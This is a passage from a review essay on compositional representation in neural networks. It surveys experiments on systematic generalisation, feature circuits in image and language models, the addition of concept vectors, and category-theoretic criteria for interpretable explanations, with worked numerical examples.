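In the experiments, networks trained on strings of one or two letters and then drew strings of up to ten. The error is an average squared distance between the drawn and correct points, calculated for each letter's segment. The figures below are for strings of ten letters. Besides the torus, the tests used two circles that touch at one point, where *ab* and *ba* are never equivalent, and the Klein bottle, a closed surface on which going around *b* reverses the direction of *a*.

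| Space | Networks with attention | Concatenation | Concatenation with a learned rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Torus | 1.54 and 2.09 | About 0.8 | About 0.8 |
| Two circles | 0.54 | 0.05 | – |
| Klein bottle, strings that need the rule | 2.26 | 1.52 | 0.82 |

The Klein bottle gives the most specific evidence for the theory. The learned rule nearly halved the error on strings where *b* comes before *a*, which need the rule, and barely changed it on the others (0.82 compared with 0.84). Extra capacity alone would probably not produce that pattern.

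The evidence against attention is weaker. On the two circles, the network with attention put only 33% of segments on the correct circle even for two-letter strings, which were in its training set. It had not learned the basic task, so we can infer little about generalisation from its failure on longer strings. Doubling the training reduced its error only from 0.54 to 0.49. A recurrent network had an error of 0.30.

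On the two circles, the concatenating network's error rose with string length from 0.002 to 0.054, although the theory also predicts that it does not depend on length. This may be partly because Sargsyan resampled every drawing to 64 points, however long the string was. All these networks were small, and most were trained on only six different strings.

### Stories as string diagrams

In *Towards a Comparative Framework for Compositional AI Models*, Duneau (2025) tests networks whose structure comes from grammar, using a method called DisCoCirc that turns a story into a string diagram. The diagram for "Alice moved to the park. Alice grabbed the milk" has wires for Alice, the park and the milk. The first sentence acts on the wires for Alice and the park, and the second acts on those for Alice and the milk.

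Two functors produce the answer to a question about the story. The syntax functor *e* sends each story to its diagram, and a second functor, *g*, sends the pieces of the diagram to computations. Duneau calls a model *M* syntactically compositional if

*M* = *g* ∘ *e*

for a known *g*. It is semantically compositional if some such *g* exists, even if nobody knows it. A lookup table of stories and answers could meet the weaker definition, because its answers might match those of a compositional model although it never uses the parts. Duneau therefore requires a known *g* before treating the diagram as an explanation of the model.

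A model generalises compositionally if giving the right answers on a set of training stories ensures that it gives the right answers on every other story that the same words and rules can produce.

The test stories come from bAbI, a collection of artificial reading exercises. In its sixth task, people move between places and pick up or drop objects, with questions such as "Is Andrew in the park?" Duneau extended this task to test the model on longer stories (productivity), synonyms (substitutivity) and new combinations of known parts (systematicity). For a fourth test, Duneau put wrong answers in the training data to see whether the model would still apply the general rule.

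Duneau compared two ways to implement the boxes. One uses small quantum circuits with one qubit per noun, simulated on ordinary hardware, and the other uses small neural networks. The score for a yes-or-no task is

score = (1 − 2 × drop) × training accuracy

where the drop is the fall in accuracy from training to test stories. A model that gets 95% right in training and 75% in the test scores (1 − 0.4) × 0.95 = 0.57. Random guessing scores 0.5, because it is equally bad on both sets.

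| Test | Quantum circuits | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|
| Longer stories | About 0.52 | About 0.52 |
| Synonyms | About 0.65 | About 0.65 |
| New combinations | Above 0.6 | At most 0.5 |
| Wrong training answers | Mostly kept to the rule with up to 30% wrong | No clear pattern |

On the first two tests, accuracy was 90% to 97% in training and 70% to 80% on the test stories. On new combinations, the neural networks with nonlinear units did no better than guessing. Duneau calls the comparison preliminary, and the neural networks needed much more tuning.

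These results matter for the claim about functors because the diagram builds composition into both types of model. Both combine the parts as the grammar requires, whatever their weights, yet they generalised poorly. Duneau found out why by examining pieces of the diagram in one of the quantum models. The model had learned to answer a question closer to "Is somebody in the park?" than to the one it was given. In a short story, the only person who goes to the park is often the one in the question, so the two questions usually have the same answer. Longer stories mention more people, and the model tended to answer "yes" when somebody else was there.

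Preserving composition is therefore not enough for generalisation, because a functor can preserve it while giving the parts the wrong meanings. The training examples also have to rule out wrong meanings that happen to fit them. But the known *g* made the mistake easier to find, because Duneau could test a single movement or person in isolation, which a lookup table would not allow.

### What a passed test leaves open

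Vegner, de Souza and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models*, argue that most machine-learning tests measure systematic behaviour, whereas Fodor and Pylyshyn were arguing about systematic representations. To judge how much a behavioural test demands, they use three levels that Hadley proposed in 1994:

- Weak systematicity covers new combinations of words that have all appeared in the same grammatical positions before. A learner that knows "John loves Mary", "Jim loves John" and "Mary loves Jim" can understand "Mary loves John".
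- Quasi-systematicity extends this to sentences inside other sentences.
- Strong systematicity covers words in positions where the learner has never encountered them, such as a name in object position that has only ever been a subject.

Many tests require less systematicity than they seem to. SCAN has 20,910 commands made from 13 words, and one popular version tests networks on a random selection of them. Even when researchers withhold 98% of the commands from training, every test command without a conjunction still appears in the training data as part of longer commands, eight times on average. Vegner and colleagues suspect that this version requires only weak systematicity. A harder version withholds all commands that combine a particular word with others, but they cite Bastings and colleagues, who argued that simple modelling tricks are enough to do well on SCAN without structured representations.

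Experiments on animals have had the same problem. To test whether animals understand "same" and "different", researchers showed them a pair of matching items and had them choose another matching pair. Some animals got the right answers by responding to how much variety each set contained, without comparing the items.

If a network can pass a test by such a shortcut, neither success nor failure reveals much about its representations. If the test does require systematicity, success is evidence of systematic representations on Fodor and Pylyshyn's view. Vegner and colleagues still want researchers to look inside the network, because systematic behaviour without such representations would answer Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge. A network that fails may lack systematic representations, or it may have them in one component while another prevents their use. Duneau's models show that a network can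 also fail when it has the structure and uses it, but some of the parts have the wrong meaning.

### Current language models

Sargsyan writes that failures of compositional generalisation persist as models grow, but cites studies from 2018, 2020 and 2023, all of which predate current language models. Neither Sargsyan nor Duneau tested a language model. Two more recent results are evidence against Sargsyan's claim: the high scores of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro on mostly new items in the letter-imagery test, and the successful edits to GPT-OSS-20b.

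These results make it hard to claim that language models cannot handle new combinations, but they don't establish strong systematicity, because neither experiment controlled what the models had encountered in training. Vegner and colleagues point out that judging whether a model recombines parts systematically requires knowing which parts it learned and in which contexts. With a small network, the researcher chooses every training sentence, but a commercial language model trains on an enormous amount of text, most of it unavailable to outsiders. A word that looks new in some position may therefore have appeared there many times during training.

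## Parts and wholes inside trained models

Researchers can examine a network's weights and activations even when they don't know what it was trained on. They have found detectors for parts such as wheels and eyes, and directions in activation space for properties such as colour, in networks that nobody designed to be compositional. It has been much harder to show that a network builds its representations of wholes from these parts.

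### Windows above wheels

In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues (2020) examined the image classifier InceptionV1 one neuron at a time. They proposed that such networks contain meaningful features, that weights connect these features into circuits people can understand, and that similar features and circuits appear in different networks. In one circuit, curve detectors combine into a circle detector. In another, detectors for eyes, snout, fur and tongue combine into a detector for a dog's head.

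The car detector takes its input from neurons that detect windows, wheels and car bodies. In this type of network, the connection between two detectors has a separate weight for each relative position in the image. The weights from the window detector are positive towards the top of the car and negative towards the bottom, and those from the wheel detector are the reverse. If the positive weights are 2 and the negative ones are −1, the windows and wheels of an upright car add 2 + 2 = 4 to the detector's input, while those of an upside-down car add −1 − 1 = −2.

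These weights therefore store a relation between the parts as well as a list of them, which the room network of 1986 could not do. However, the relation holds only for one arrangement in the image. *Zoom In* describes separate pathways for left-facing and right-facing dog heads, which later join into a detector for both. A schema that specified the snout's position relative to the head, rather than the image, would need only one pathway.

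In the next layer, the network spreads its information about cars over several neurons that mainly respond to dogs. Such overlap, called superposition, lets a network encode more features than it has neurons. It also means that a part often doesn't correspond to a single neuron, so many researchers now look for directions, which are particular combinations of activation across many neurons.

### Four tests for concepts

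In 1998 the philosopher Jerry Fodor listed conditions that any concept has to meet. Lovering and Pavlick (2022), in *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks*, turned several of them into tests modelled on unit tests, the short programs software engineers use to check one function at a time. Their images fall into 18 classes with invented names. Each class combines one of three layouts (horizontal, vertical or ring), one of three shapes (rectangle, oval or polygon) and one of two outlines (clean or fuzzy). A "dax", for example, is a horizontal arrangement of clean ovals.

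Lovering and Pavlick tested five networks. Three had already been trained on photographs, two of them with captions, and their weights were kept fixed. The other two were trained only on the new images. Lovering and Pavlick trained simple classifiers on top of each network, some to name the class and others to detect a single property such as "oval". They removed a property by erasing the direction in the network's output that best distinguished that property's values.

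| Test | What Lovering and Pavlick did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Grounded: the name depends on the right visible properties | Changed one property of an image and kept everything else the same | Passed, with about 98% correct |
| Type: a property has the same representation in every combination | Trained a detector on some classes and used it on others | Largely passed, with about 75% correct after the least varied training and more after varied training |
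| Modular: one property can go while the others stay | Erased a property, then ran the detectors for all three | Largely passed, with some damage to other properties after the least varied training |
| Causal: the network uses the property to choose the name | Erased a property, then checked whether the chosen name still had the right value for it | All five networks failed |

The result of the first test depended on the training images. When 99% of the images in each class had the same colour, the networks that had learned from photographs named only 75% of recoloured images correctly, compared with 5.6% for guessing.

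The failure on the last test is the most informative result. After Lovering and Pavlick erased layout, the layout detector did little better than guessing, but the naming classifier still chose names with the right layout far more often than chance. The classifier must have used information about layout that the detector did not. The network may represent "dax" as a symbol of its own, alongside its separate representations of "oval" and "horizontal". Or the eraser may have been too weak, since it removed only one direction. Erasing more directions did not help, because it damaged all the properties at once.

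Lovering and Pavlick also considered whether the network detects properties in early layers and combines them later. The properties did become detectable before the classes, and the error rates for classes were close to those predicted by combining the error rates for properties. To use invented numbers, a layer that identifies layout and shape correctly 90% of the time each and outline 80% of the time should get 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8 ≈ 65% of classes right, if the errors are independent. But the property detectors and the class classifiers made their mistakes on different images until the final layer, so the similar error rates do not show that the classes depended on the detected properties.

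For the networks with unchanged weights, the researchers had also added the naming classifier, so its failure is weak evidence about how those networks use their own representations. The classes are plain conjunctions, in which the order of the properties makes no difference, so none of the four tests could have shown whether a network represents who loves whom. The later editing experiments on GPT-OSS-20b addressed both limitations by changing roles inside a language model and observing the model's own answers.

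### Eyes in ASCII, SVG and prose

Language models can read and write pictures as text. ASCII art uses typed characters, such as two @ signs for eyes, and SVG is a code that lists shapes with their positions and sizes. Tarng, Goel and Kauvar (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, looked for features that respond to the same thing in both formats. Their Anthropic colleagues Gurnee, Ameisen and others had just studied how a language model handles line wrapping, in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2025). Tarng and colleagues ask readers to treat their findings like preliminary results a colleague presents at a lab meeting.

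Researchers used sparse autoencoders, the standard tool for finding feature directions, on middle layers of several Claude models. They had Claude draw smiley faces and deleted any comments that described the drawings. In Claude Haiku 3.5, one feature responded to the eyes in the ASCII face, the circles used as eyes in the SVG face, and prose about eyes in several languages. Other features responded to mouths, ears, or whole cats and dogs.

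Whether the eye feature responds to a shape depends on what comes before it. An @ alone does not activate the feature, but an @ after an underscore and a few slashes that suggest the top of a head does. An SVG circle activates it only after a larger circle for the face. When the researchers moved the eyes ahead of the rest of the face in the code, the feature stopped responding. These models process text from beginning to end, so when they reached the eyes, nothing before them indicated a face.

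In a drawing of a dog, a feature for mouths responded most strongly to one of the curves that formed the muzzle. After the researchers moved those curves away from the eyes in the drawing's code, the feature responded most strongly to the dog's red collar instead. In another drawing of a dog, made by a person, no nose feature responded until the researchers put the nose after the eyes in the code.

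These results fit Letter Spirit's distinction between roles and fillers. A circle has no fixed meaning, and the face gives it the role of eye. In the car detector, evidence for the parts supports the whole, whereas here evidence for the whole also determines what the parts are. But a feature that responds to any eye does not record whether it is the left or the right one. Tarng and colleagues also did not report a test with two faces, where the model would have to track which face each eye belongs to.

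They also changed features while Claude Sonnet 4.5's base model was drawing. Their prompt gave the code for a smiling SVG face and asked for a similar one. When they pushed a feature called "say smile" in the negative direction, the new face frowned, and at half the strength, its mouth was straight. A feature for "cat" added ears, whiskers and a muzzle, and one for "wrinkles" added wrinkles, while the drawings kept their simple style.

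These edits worked best with features that make the model more likely to produce a related word, and less well with features that respond to a part in the input. The experiments therefore show that the model uses some features to draw parts and that other features recognise parts, but they do not show that recognising eyes and a mouth causes the model to recognise a face. Tarng and colleagues leave open how the features become active, and they present selected drawings without a success rate.

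*Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) examines relations between parent and child concepts in four language models and five domains. It reports that linear methods can recover these relations from the models' activations, and that editing the corresponding directions changes the next word the models predict. Each domain mostly uses its own subspace of about 150 to 250 dimensions, but the hierarchies have very similar structures inside those subspaces. However, a hierarchy of concepts need not be a hierarchy of parts. For example, a poodle is a kind of dog, not a part of one in the way that an eye is part of a face.

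In *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) describe circuits that combine visual and semantic concepts in stages and use steering to check them.

### Small white birds

If a network represents concepts as directions, the simplest way to combine two of them is to add them. Stein, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Compositionality in Concept Learning*, tried this with CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. They used principal component analysis (PCA), a standard statistical method, to find one direction for white birds and another for small birds. The images that best matched each direction showed the right kind of bird, but those that best matched the sum of the two directions did not show small white birds.

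The sum of two accurate detectors can be misleading. Suppose a network represents colour on one axis, with red at +1 and blue at −1, and shape on another, with spheres at +1 and cubes at −1. A method extracts (3, −2) as the direction for red and (0, 1) as the direction for spheres.

| Object | Network's vector | Match with "red" | Match with "sphere" | Match with the sum, (3, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
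| Red sphere | (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Red cube | (1, −1) | 5 | −1 | 4 |
| Blue sphere | (−1, 1) | −5 | 1 | −4 |
| Blue cube | (−1, −1) | −1 | −1 | −2 |

The match is the dot product of the two vectors. Its sign perfectly separates red from blue and spheres from cubes, but the sum of the red and sphere vectors ranks red cubes above red spheres. If the vector for red were (1, 0), the sum would be (1, 1) and red spheres would rank first.

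To find out whether CLIP or the extraction method was at fault, Stein and colleagues used labelled images to calculate an average vector for each concept. They then trained a linear model to predict a combination, such as a red sphere, from an image's similarity to the vectors for "red" and "sphere". They did the same for birds of three colours and three sizes. For text, they used vectors from the language model Llama 2 for true and false statements on three topics. A score of 1 means every correct example ranked above every incorrect one.

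| Source of the concept vectors | Coloured shapes | Birds | Statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averages of labelled examples | 1.000 | 0.808 | 0.625 |
| PCA | 0.981 | 0.663 | 0.467 |
| Clustering | 0.834 | 0.651 | 0.551 |
| Dictionary learning | 0.891 | 0.650 | 0.533 |
| The new method | 1.000 | 0.648 | 0.545 |
| Random vectors | 0.568 | 0.445 | 0.461 |

The averages did best everywhere, so much of the failure came from the extraction methods. But even the averages combined imperfectly for birds and poorly for statements, which suggests that addition describes these models less well when the data is less artificial.

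Among the average vectors for coloured shapes, colours were roughly at right angles to shapes, but two colours or two shapes were not at right angles to each other. The cosine similarity (1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle) was −0.03 between red and sphere and −0.49 between red and green. The second value is partly due to arithmetic, because Stein and colleagues had subtracted the overall average, which makes the vectors for three equally common colours add up to zero. If those vectors are also equally long, they lie 120° apart, with a similarity of exactly −0.5.

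Their remedy, Compositional Concept Extraction, builds the right angles into the search:

1. It looks for a small subspace in which the examples form clear clusters, adjusting the subspace and the clusters in turn.
2. It takes the centre of each cluster as a concept, so that one subspace might supply all the colours.
3. It removes that subspace from every vector and searches what remains for the next kind of concept, such as shapes.

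The new method's concepts were the most similar to the labelled averages on all three datasets. The similarity was 0.99 for coloured shapes, compared with 0.75 for the best earlier method. For birds it was 0.77 compared with 0.72, and for statements 0.80 compared with 0.69. A sum of the new concepts also reconstructed individual examples slightly better than the earlier methods did. In classification tests on full datasets, the method did poorly with few concepts but overtook the other unsupervised methods as the number grew.

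However, the table shows a gain in predicting combinations only for coloured shapes. For birds, the new method scored slightly lower than PCA. The evidence that it repairs "small white birds" is therefore mainly selected images and the closer match to the averages. Stein and colleagues also set aside phrases that do not combine by addition, such as "hot dog", and they treat "(small blue) car" and "small (blue car)" as the same.

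Zhou (2026), in *Sparse Visual Thought Circuits in Vision-Language Models*, asked whether features combine when used to change a model's behaviour. In the vision-language model Qwen3-VL-8B, Zhou selected two sets of sparse-autoencoder features, one associated with a type of visual question and the other with complex reasoning in general. Strengthening the first set raised accuracy on test questions from 70.8% by 0.37 percentage points, but changing both sets together lowered it by 1.71 points. Three other models also lost accuracy when Zhou changed both sets, although one also did so with the first set alone.

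Zhou concludes that the features are not modular, but the two conditions differ in more than the number of sets. Zhou used a scale of 2 for the single set and 0.5 for both sets together, to make the total size of the change equal. According to the formula for the intervention, a scale of 2 doubles a feature and a scale of 0.5 halves it, so the experiment compares strengthening some useful features with weakening all of them. A loss of accuracy in the second case could simply mean that the model needs the features. A fairer test would strengthen both sets by smaller amounts.

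### Attributes as arrows

In category theory, a property such as "red" can be an arrow instead of an object. Chytas, Kim and Singh use this idea in *Understanding Multi-compositional learning in Vision and Language models via Category Theory* to recognise new combinations, such as a red car after training on red apples and blue cars. They observe that most earlier methods treated each attribute-object pair as a point in a product, with no arrows between pairs, so "small car" and "red car" were not connected.

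In their alternative, the objects are phrases, and "red" is an arrow from any phrase that lacks the word to the same phrase with it. A functor *W* sends phrases to vectors and sends each attribute to a function on vectors, written τ. It has to satisfy

*W*(small cute dog) = τ_small(τ_cute(*W*(dog)))

The system therefore learns one vector for "dog" and one function for each attribute, and represents longer phrases by applying the functions in turn. Chytas and colleagues built such a network, CatCom, which uses an attention module to combine the attribute with whatever it modifies. The network's design guarantees that the equation holds, as in Sargsyan's network for drawing loops.

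CatCom was tested on images with new pairs of attributes and objects, using a score that balances performance on familiar and new pairs. The scores are low because the datasets contain many plausible wrong answers.

| Method | MIT-States (varied objects) | UT-Zappos (shoes) | C-GQA (varied scenes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best earlier method | 6.5 | 33.0 | 3.6 |
| CatCom | 6.3 | 35.3 | 4.3 |

With several attributes at once, CatCom scored 84.7 on one dataset, compared with 84.5 for the best earlier method, and 87.9 on another, compared with 88.4. CatCom can therefore perform well with the constraint, but these results do not isolate the constraint's effect, because CatCom's attention module also differs from the components in the other methods.

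Chytas and colleagues then looked for the same structure in nine existing models that process text, including BERT, GPT-2, Mistral and the text part of CLIP. They took the vector for "an image of a small car" and subtracted the vector for "an image of a car" to get the arrow for "small" at "car". Doing this for many objects and attributes, they checked whether

τ_small and red = τ_small + τ_red

On average, the models came close. The exceptions mostly involved rare words and unlikely combinations, such as "young, bumpy otter". The colour "puce" failed with every attribute it was combined with. "Mini" was also unusual, and Chytas and colleagues suspect that CLIP had learned it from pictures of the Mini Cooper. Colour words such as "lemon" and "salmon" changed meaning when paired with the object "can", because "lemon can" probably means a can of lemons.

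However, part of the agreement follows from how they made the vectors. They averaged the model's output vectors for all the words in a phrase. Consider a model that gives every word a fixed vector and ignores context completely. Let *S* be the sum of the five word vectors in "an image of a car", and let *a* and *b* be the vectors for "small" and "red". Ignoring punctuation, the two sides of the equation are

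(*S* + *a* + *b*)/7 − *S*/5 = (*a* + *b*)/7 − 2*S*/35

[(*S* + *a*)/6 − *S*/5] + [(*S* + *b*)/6 − *S*/5] = (*a* + *b*)/6 − 2*S*/30

The second result is exactly 7/6 times the first, so both point in the same direction whatever the words are. A model with no understanding of phrases would nearly pass. The failures are more informative than the successes because they show where context changes what a word contributes.

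The equation is also narrower than the theory behind it, because it uses addition, which gives the same result in any order, whereas applying functions in a different order can change the result. A model that passed this test might still confuse phrases whose meaning depends on the order of their modifiers.

### Echoes of a feature

A sum such as "small" plus "red" does not record which object each feature belongs to, so a model that keeps two objects apart needs additional structure. Wattenberg and Viégas warn that this structure could make the tools that search for features give misleading results. Their arguments are conjectural, and they offer them as a reason for new experiments.

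One binding method described earlier represents an ordered pair of items *x* and *y* as *x* + *Ay*, where the matrix *A* marks the second place. Suppose "red" is (1, 0, 0, 0), "round" is (0, 1, 0, 0), and *A* moves the first two numbers to the last two places. A red item followed by a round one is then (1, 0, 0, 1), and a round item followed by a red one is (0, 1, 1, 0). A sparse autoencoder trained on many such pairs would probably find four directions, one for each number, with two representing "red" and two representing "round".

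Wattenberg and Viégas call the extra directions echo features. In this small example, the two directions for "red" are obviously connected, but a realistic matrix would mix hundreds of numbers, and they would look unrelated. A model with 1,000 features would appear to have 2,000 if it stored pairs this way, and 3,000 if it stored lists of three. If it used a compressed tensor product instead, it could appear to have as many as a million (1,000 × 1,000).

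Echoes could also make a feature good for predicting behaviour but poor for controlling it. In an example from Wattenberg and Viégas, a layer adds information about the previous word to each word's vector. The model then has one direction for "this word is toxic" and another for "the previous word was toxic". A researcher who trains a classifier on the last word of each prompt, which is often a harmless word such as "the", will find only the second direction.

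Suppose both directions are active at strength 1, and the toxicity of the next word is 0.8 times the first direction's strength plus 0.2 times the second's. Erasing the second direction reduces the classifier's reading from 1 to 0, but toxicity falls only from 1 to 0.8. Wattenberg and Viégas cite several studies in which the best direction for predicting a behaviour differed from the best one for changing it. The failed causal test by Lovering and Pavlick has the same pattern, although any redundant information about layout would explain it, not just an echo.

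Standard tools can also miss structure entirely. A model might have features for "inspiring" and "architecture" that are common enough for a tool to find, but a feature for their combination that is too rare to detect. Tools can miss the identity tags described earlier, too. Wattenberg and Viégas call such undetected information "dark matter".

Some evidence suggests that features do multiply. In one language model, researchers found separate features for prepositions in scientific text and prepositions in discussions of poetry, but no single feature for English prepositions. This could come from binding, or the model might treat the two kinds of text differently.

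### Are the features independent?

These problems affect a wider dispute about whether a model's activations are just sums of independent features. The modest claim is that many concepts correspond to directions. A stronger claim is that a long enough list of these directions, each with its own meaning, would describe everything the model represents.

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) defends the comparison between features and concepts. Its main example is a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in the model Claude 3 Sonnet. The feature responds to the bridge's name, to descriptions in different languages and to photographs, and its strongest responses are only to that bridge. It also influences what the model writes. When researchers strengthened it, the model mentioned the bridge in answer to unrelated questions, including one about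 the food at McDonald's.

Beckmann and Queloz also explain why training would produce such features. A model predicts what comes next better if it treats different descriptions of the bridge alike when they lead to similar continuations. Superposition lets it store far more features than it has dimensions, because a space with many dimensions has room for that many directions that are almost at right angles. Anthropic's researchers identified millions of features in Claude 3 Sonnet, which would be hard to explain if directions had no special connection with meaning.

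*Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (2026), however, points out that rebuilding an activation vector from features does not prove that those features are the vector's basic units of meaning. For example, a list of 12 features, such as "red" and "small", could describe each four-property picture from the experiment on conceptual spaces using four entries. A list of 81 features, one for every complete combination, could describe each picture using only one. A tool designed to keep few entries active would select the second list, which has no separate entries for the individual properties.

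The paper accepts that the readability of features is some evidence that they are parts of meaning, but features can look more readable than they are. Beckmann and Queloz themselves warn that the features sparse autoencoders find may not generalise to new data, that people may misinterpret them, and that some may reflect statistical accidents. One concept can also split into several narrower features, and a general feature can stop responding in cases that a more specific one covers. For example, a feature for animals might ignore dogs.

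A deeper objection is that a model may use knowledge that has no direction of its own. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that a system can follow a rule without containing any item that represents it. A chess program might always move its knights legally because of how its parts work together, with no separate feature for the rule. A complete list of the program's features would then omit a rule that it follows.

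The evidence strongly supports the modest claim but not the ambitious one. Too many directions predict and change behaviour for the match to be a coincidence, but Fel and colleagues found that many concepts in a vision model are better described by several dimensions than by one direction. The word "independent" is the weakest part of the claim. In the edits to GPT-OSS-20b, a word kept its identity when it changed roles, and the fitted model usually predicted combinations that the researchers had left out. If the features were unrelated, there would be no reason to expect such predictions to work, as Fodor and Pylyshyn had argued about "John-as-agent" and "John-as-patient".

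Directions and roles are compatible, however. In the pair *x* + *Ay*, every item in each place has its own direction, and the matrix *A* connects the two sets. Wattenberg and Viégas suggest looking for a single linear transformation that matches up many redundant features. A researcher could estimate it from some of the pairs, such as the features for a red first object and a red second object, then apply it to the direction for a round first object to predict the direction for a round second object. If changing the predicted direction altered the shape of the second object without affecting the first, the two features would share a part. If every direction had to be learned separately, the features would be independent.

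## Explaining a trained network as a composition of parts

An explanation of how a network gets from its input to its answer has to identify the network's features and describe how they work together, just as a schema needs both slots and relations. Some researchers have used category theory to define what such an explanation consists of and what makes one explanation better than another.

### Diagrams with explained boxes

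*Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI* (Tull, Lorenz and colleagues, 2024) describes an AI model as a string diagram, whose boxes represent the model's steps, and a functor that assigns a definite computation to each box. For example, training a network changes the functor but not the diagram, because it changes only what the boxes compute.

Almost any AI model fits this description, so a diagram alone does not make a model understandable. Tull and colleagues therefore add an interpretation, which assigns human terms to as much of the model as possible. These terms name boxes and wires, as well as particular values. In an image model, for instance, a wire might be called "brightness", with 0 meaning "dark" and 1 meaning "bright".

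A decision tree that classifies rooms would have a complete interpretation, because every box and wire in its diagram has a meaning. The first box checks for an oven and outputs "kitchen" if there is one. Otherwise the next box checks for a bed, and so on. Anyone can follow the diagram to see why the tree classified a room as a bedroom. A transformer also has a string diagram, with boxes for its attention heads, the units that move information between positions. But usually nobody knows in advance what a particular head does. Only the input text and output words have meanings that are known from the start.

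Tull and colleagues call models with many explained parts compositionally interpretable. Their examples include causal models, the conceptual-space models that learned coloured shapes, and the DisCoCirc models that Duneau tested on stories. They describe three kinds of explanation that such models allow:

- If no chain of wires leads from an input to an output, that input cannot have affected the output. A tree with no wire for wall colour cannot have used wall colour.
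- A researcher can cut a wire and insert a different value to find out what the model would have answered.
- If the model satisfies certain equations between diagrams, a researcher can use them to prove something about its answers. For example, an equation might guarantee that the order of two observations makes no difference.

They leave open how a model could learn such a structure from data.

### Matching structure with behaviour

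*From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) is about finding a diagram that explains an already trained network. It calls an explanation behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the network's.

The first requirement is a commuting condition. Let *F*(*f*) be the computation that the functor assigns to box *f*. One map, *S*, explains the box as a part of the diagram, and another map, *B*, explains a computation by what it does. The two must agree:

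*S*(*f*) = *B*(*F*(*f*))

Suppose a researcher labels a box in the diagram "wheel detector" because it is connected to a car detector. If tests then show that the box responds to anything round, including clock faces, the label has to change. An explanation based only on the diagram can mislabel boxes in this way, while one based only on behaviour leaves out how the network produces that behaviour.

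Calling every box "a mathematical function" would satisfy this condition, so Gauderis and colleagues add a stricter one. It must be possible to rebuild each box's computation from its explanation. If *Q* turns explanations back into computations, then for every box

distance between *F*(*f*) and *Q*(*S*(*f*)) ≤ ε

where ε is the largest error the user will accept. Suppose the explanation is "doubles its input" and the box really multiplies by 2.1. For inputs between 0 and 1, the error is at most 0.1, but for an input of 10 it is 1. The explanation can therefore pass or fail depending on which inputs the user cares about. Including inputs produced by interventions makes it a test of causal faithfulness.

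Gauderis and colleagues say that an explanation that recovers every component also recovers the behaviour of the whole. This is true if every match is exact, but if small errors are allowed, they can accumulate. Suppose three boxes in a row each multiply their input by 2.1, while the explanation says that each one doubles it. An input of 1 then gives 2.1 × 2.1 × 2.1 ≈ 9.3 instead of the predicted 8. A user who accepts small errors in the parts therefore still has to check the whole.

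### Counting the bits

A printout of all a network's weights would describe it exactly but would not help a reader understand it. To compare explanations, Gauderis and colleagues use minimum description length, the principle of preferring the description that takes the fewest bits. Scientists usually apply this principle to noisy data, where they must balance the length of a theory against the length of the corrections it needs. A network's weights are known exactly, so Gauderis and colleagues instead set a limit on the error and look for the shortest explanation within it.

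The length of an explanation depends on what its reader already knows, which makes it hard to measure. The paper replaces it with the sum of two costs:

- The representation cost is the number of bits needed to describe the diagram and the computation in each box.
- The interpretation cost is the number of bits needed to explain what those computations mean in human terms.

The first theorem is that the shortest explanation of the whole network is never longer than this sum. This is because describing the network's parts, their connections and how to interpret them is always one way to explain it, though a shorter explanation may exist.

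A refinement replaces the diagram with another one that computes the same thing. In symbols, *R* translates the old diagram into the new one, whose functor is *F*′, and

*F*(*f*) = *F*′(*R*(*f*))

The refinement is compressive if it doesn't raise the representation cost. The paper illustrates this with a network that identifies animals and their colours. In a simpler version with invented numbers, a network has already sorted the shape in a picture into one of 10 types and the colour into one of 8, and now has to name the animal and the colour. It could use one table with an entry for each of the 80 pairs, or separate tables for the 10 animals and the 8 colours. Suppose each entry takes 8 bits and each box or wire takes 16.

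| | One table | Two tables |
|---|---|---|
| Entries | 80 × 8 = 640 | (10 + 8) × 8 = 144 |
| Boxes and wires | 4 × 16 = 64 | 6 × 16 = 96 |
| Representation cost | 704 | 240 |

The single table is one box with two incoming wires and one outgoing wire. Splitting it in two adds bits for the wiring but saves 464 bits overall. The split works only if the name of the animal doesn't depend on its colour. If the network outputs "panther" for a black leopard, the two tables give the wrong answer, and the diagram needs another box for exceptions. If most of the 80 pairs had names of their own, the single table would take fewer bits.

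The network in Gauderis and colleagues' example distinguishes two animals and two colours using 64 input features. With bits counted as before, describing it as a single box takes 2,096 bits. A diagram with separate boxes for animals and colours takes 1,824 bits, but one wire carries information about the animal to the colour box, which doesn't use it. The final refinement removes this wire and its eight weights, reducing the total to 1,744 bits. This saves only 80 bits, but the diagram now shows that the network judges animal and colour separately.

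### The parsimony criterion

A shorter diagram can be harder to understand. The parsimony criterion therefore accepts a refinement only if

fall in representation cost ≥ rise in interpretation cost

In the invented example, suppose the meaning of the single table takes 100 bits to explain and that of the two tables takes 150. The explanation grows by 50 bits, much less than the 464 bits saved, so the split is an improvement. Another split of the same size might mix animals with colours in each part and take 700 bits to explain. The explanation would then grow by 600 bits, more than the 464 saved, so that split would fail the criterion.

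The proof is simple because the criterion only rearranges the requirement that the explanation's total length must not increase. The criterion also compares upper limits on length rather than the lengths of the shortest possible explanations. An exact refinement changes neither the network's overall computation nor the shortest explanation of it. Only the explanation that goes through the parts gets shorter, and a person needs that explanation to trace an answer back to its causes.

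Using the criterion requires measuring how hard a diagram is to interpret, and Gauderis and colleagues have no direct way to do this. They prove that every compressive refinement meets the criterion if the coding scheme always gives shorter codes to diagrams that are easier to interpret, so the problem becomes finding such a scheme. They suggest favouring properties that researchers already associate with readable models, such as few connections, few dimensions and hierarchical structure.

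The hope that this will work for large networks depends on a conjecture called the "weak principle of explanatory optimism". Roughly, the conjecture is that people can understand most of the important behaviour of a system that has learned to explain the world in some way. The theorems do not depend on it. If the conjecture is false for some network, a search with a suitable code should find no helpful refinement.

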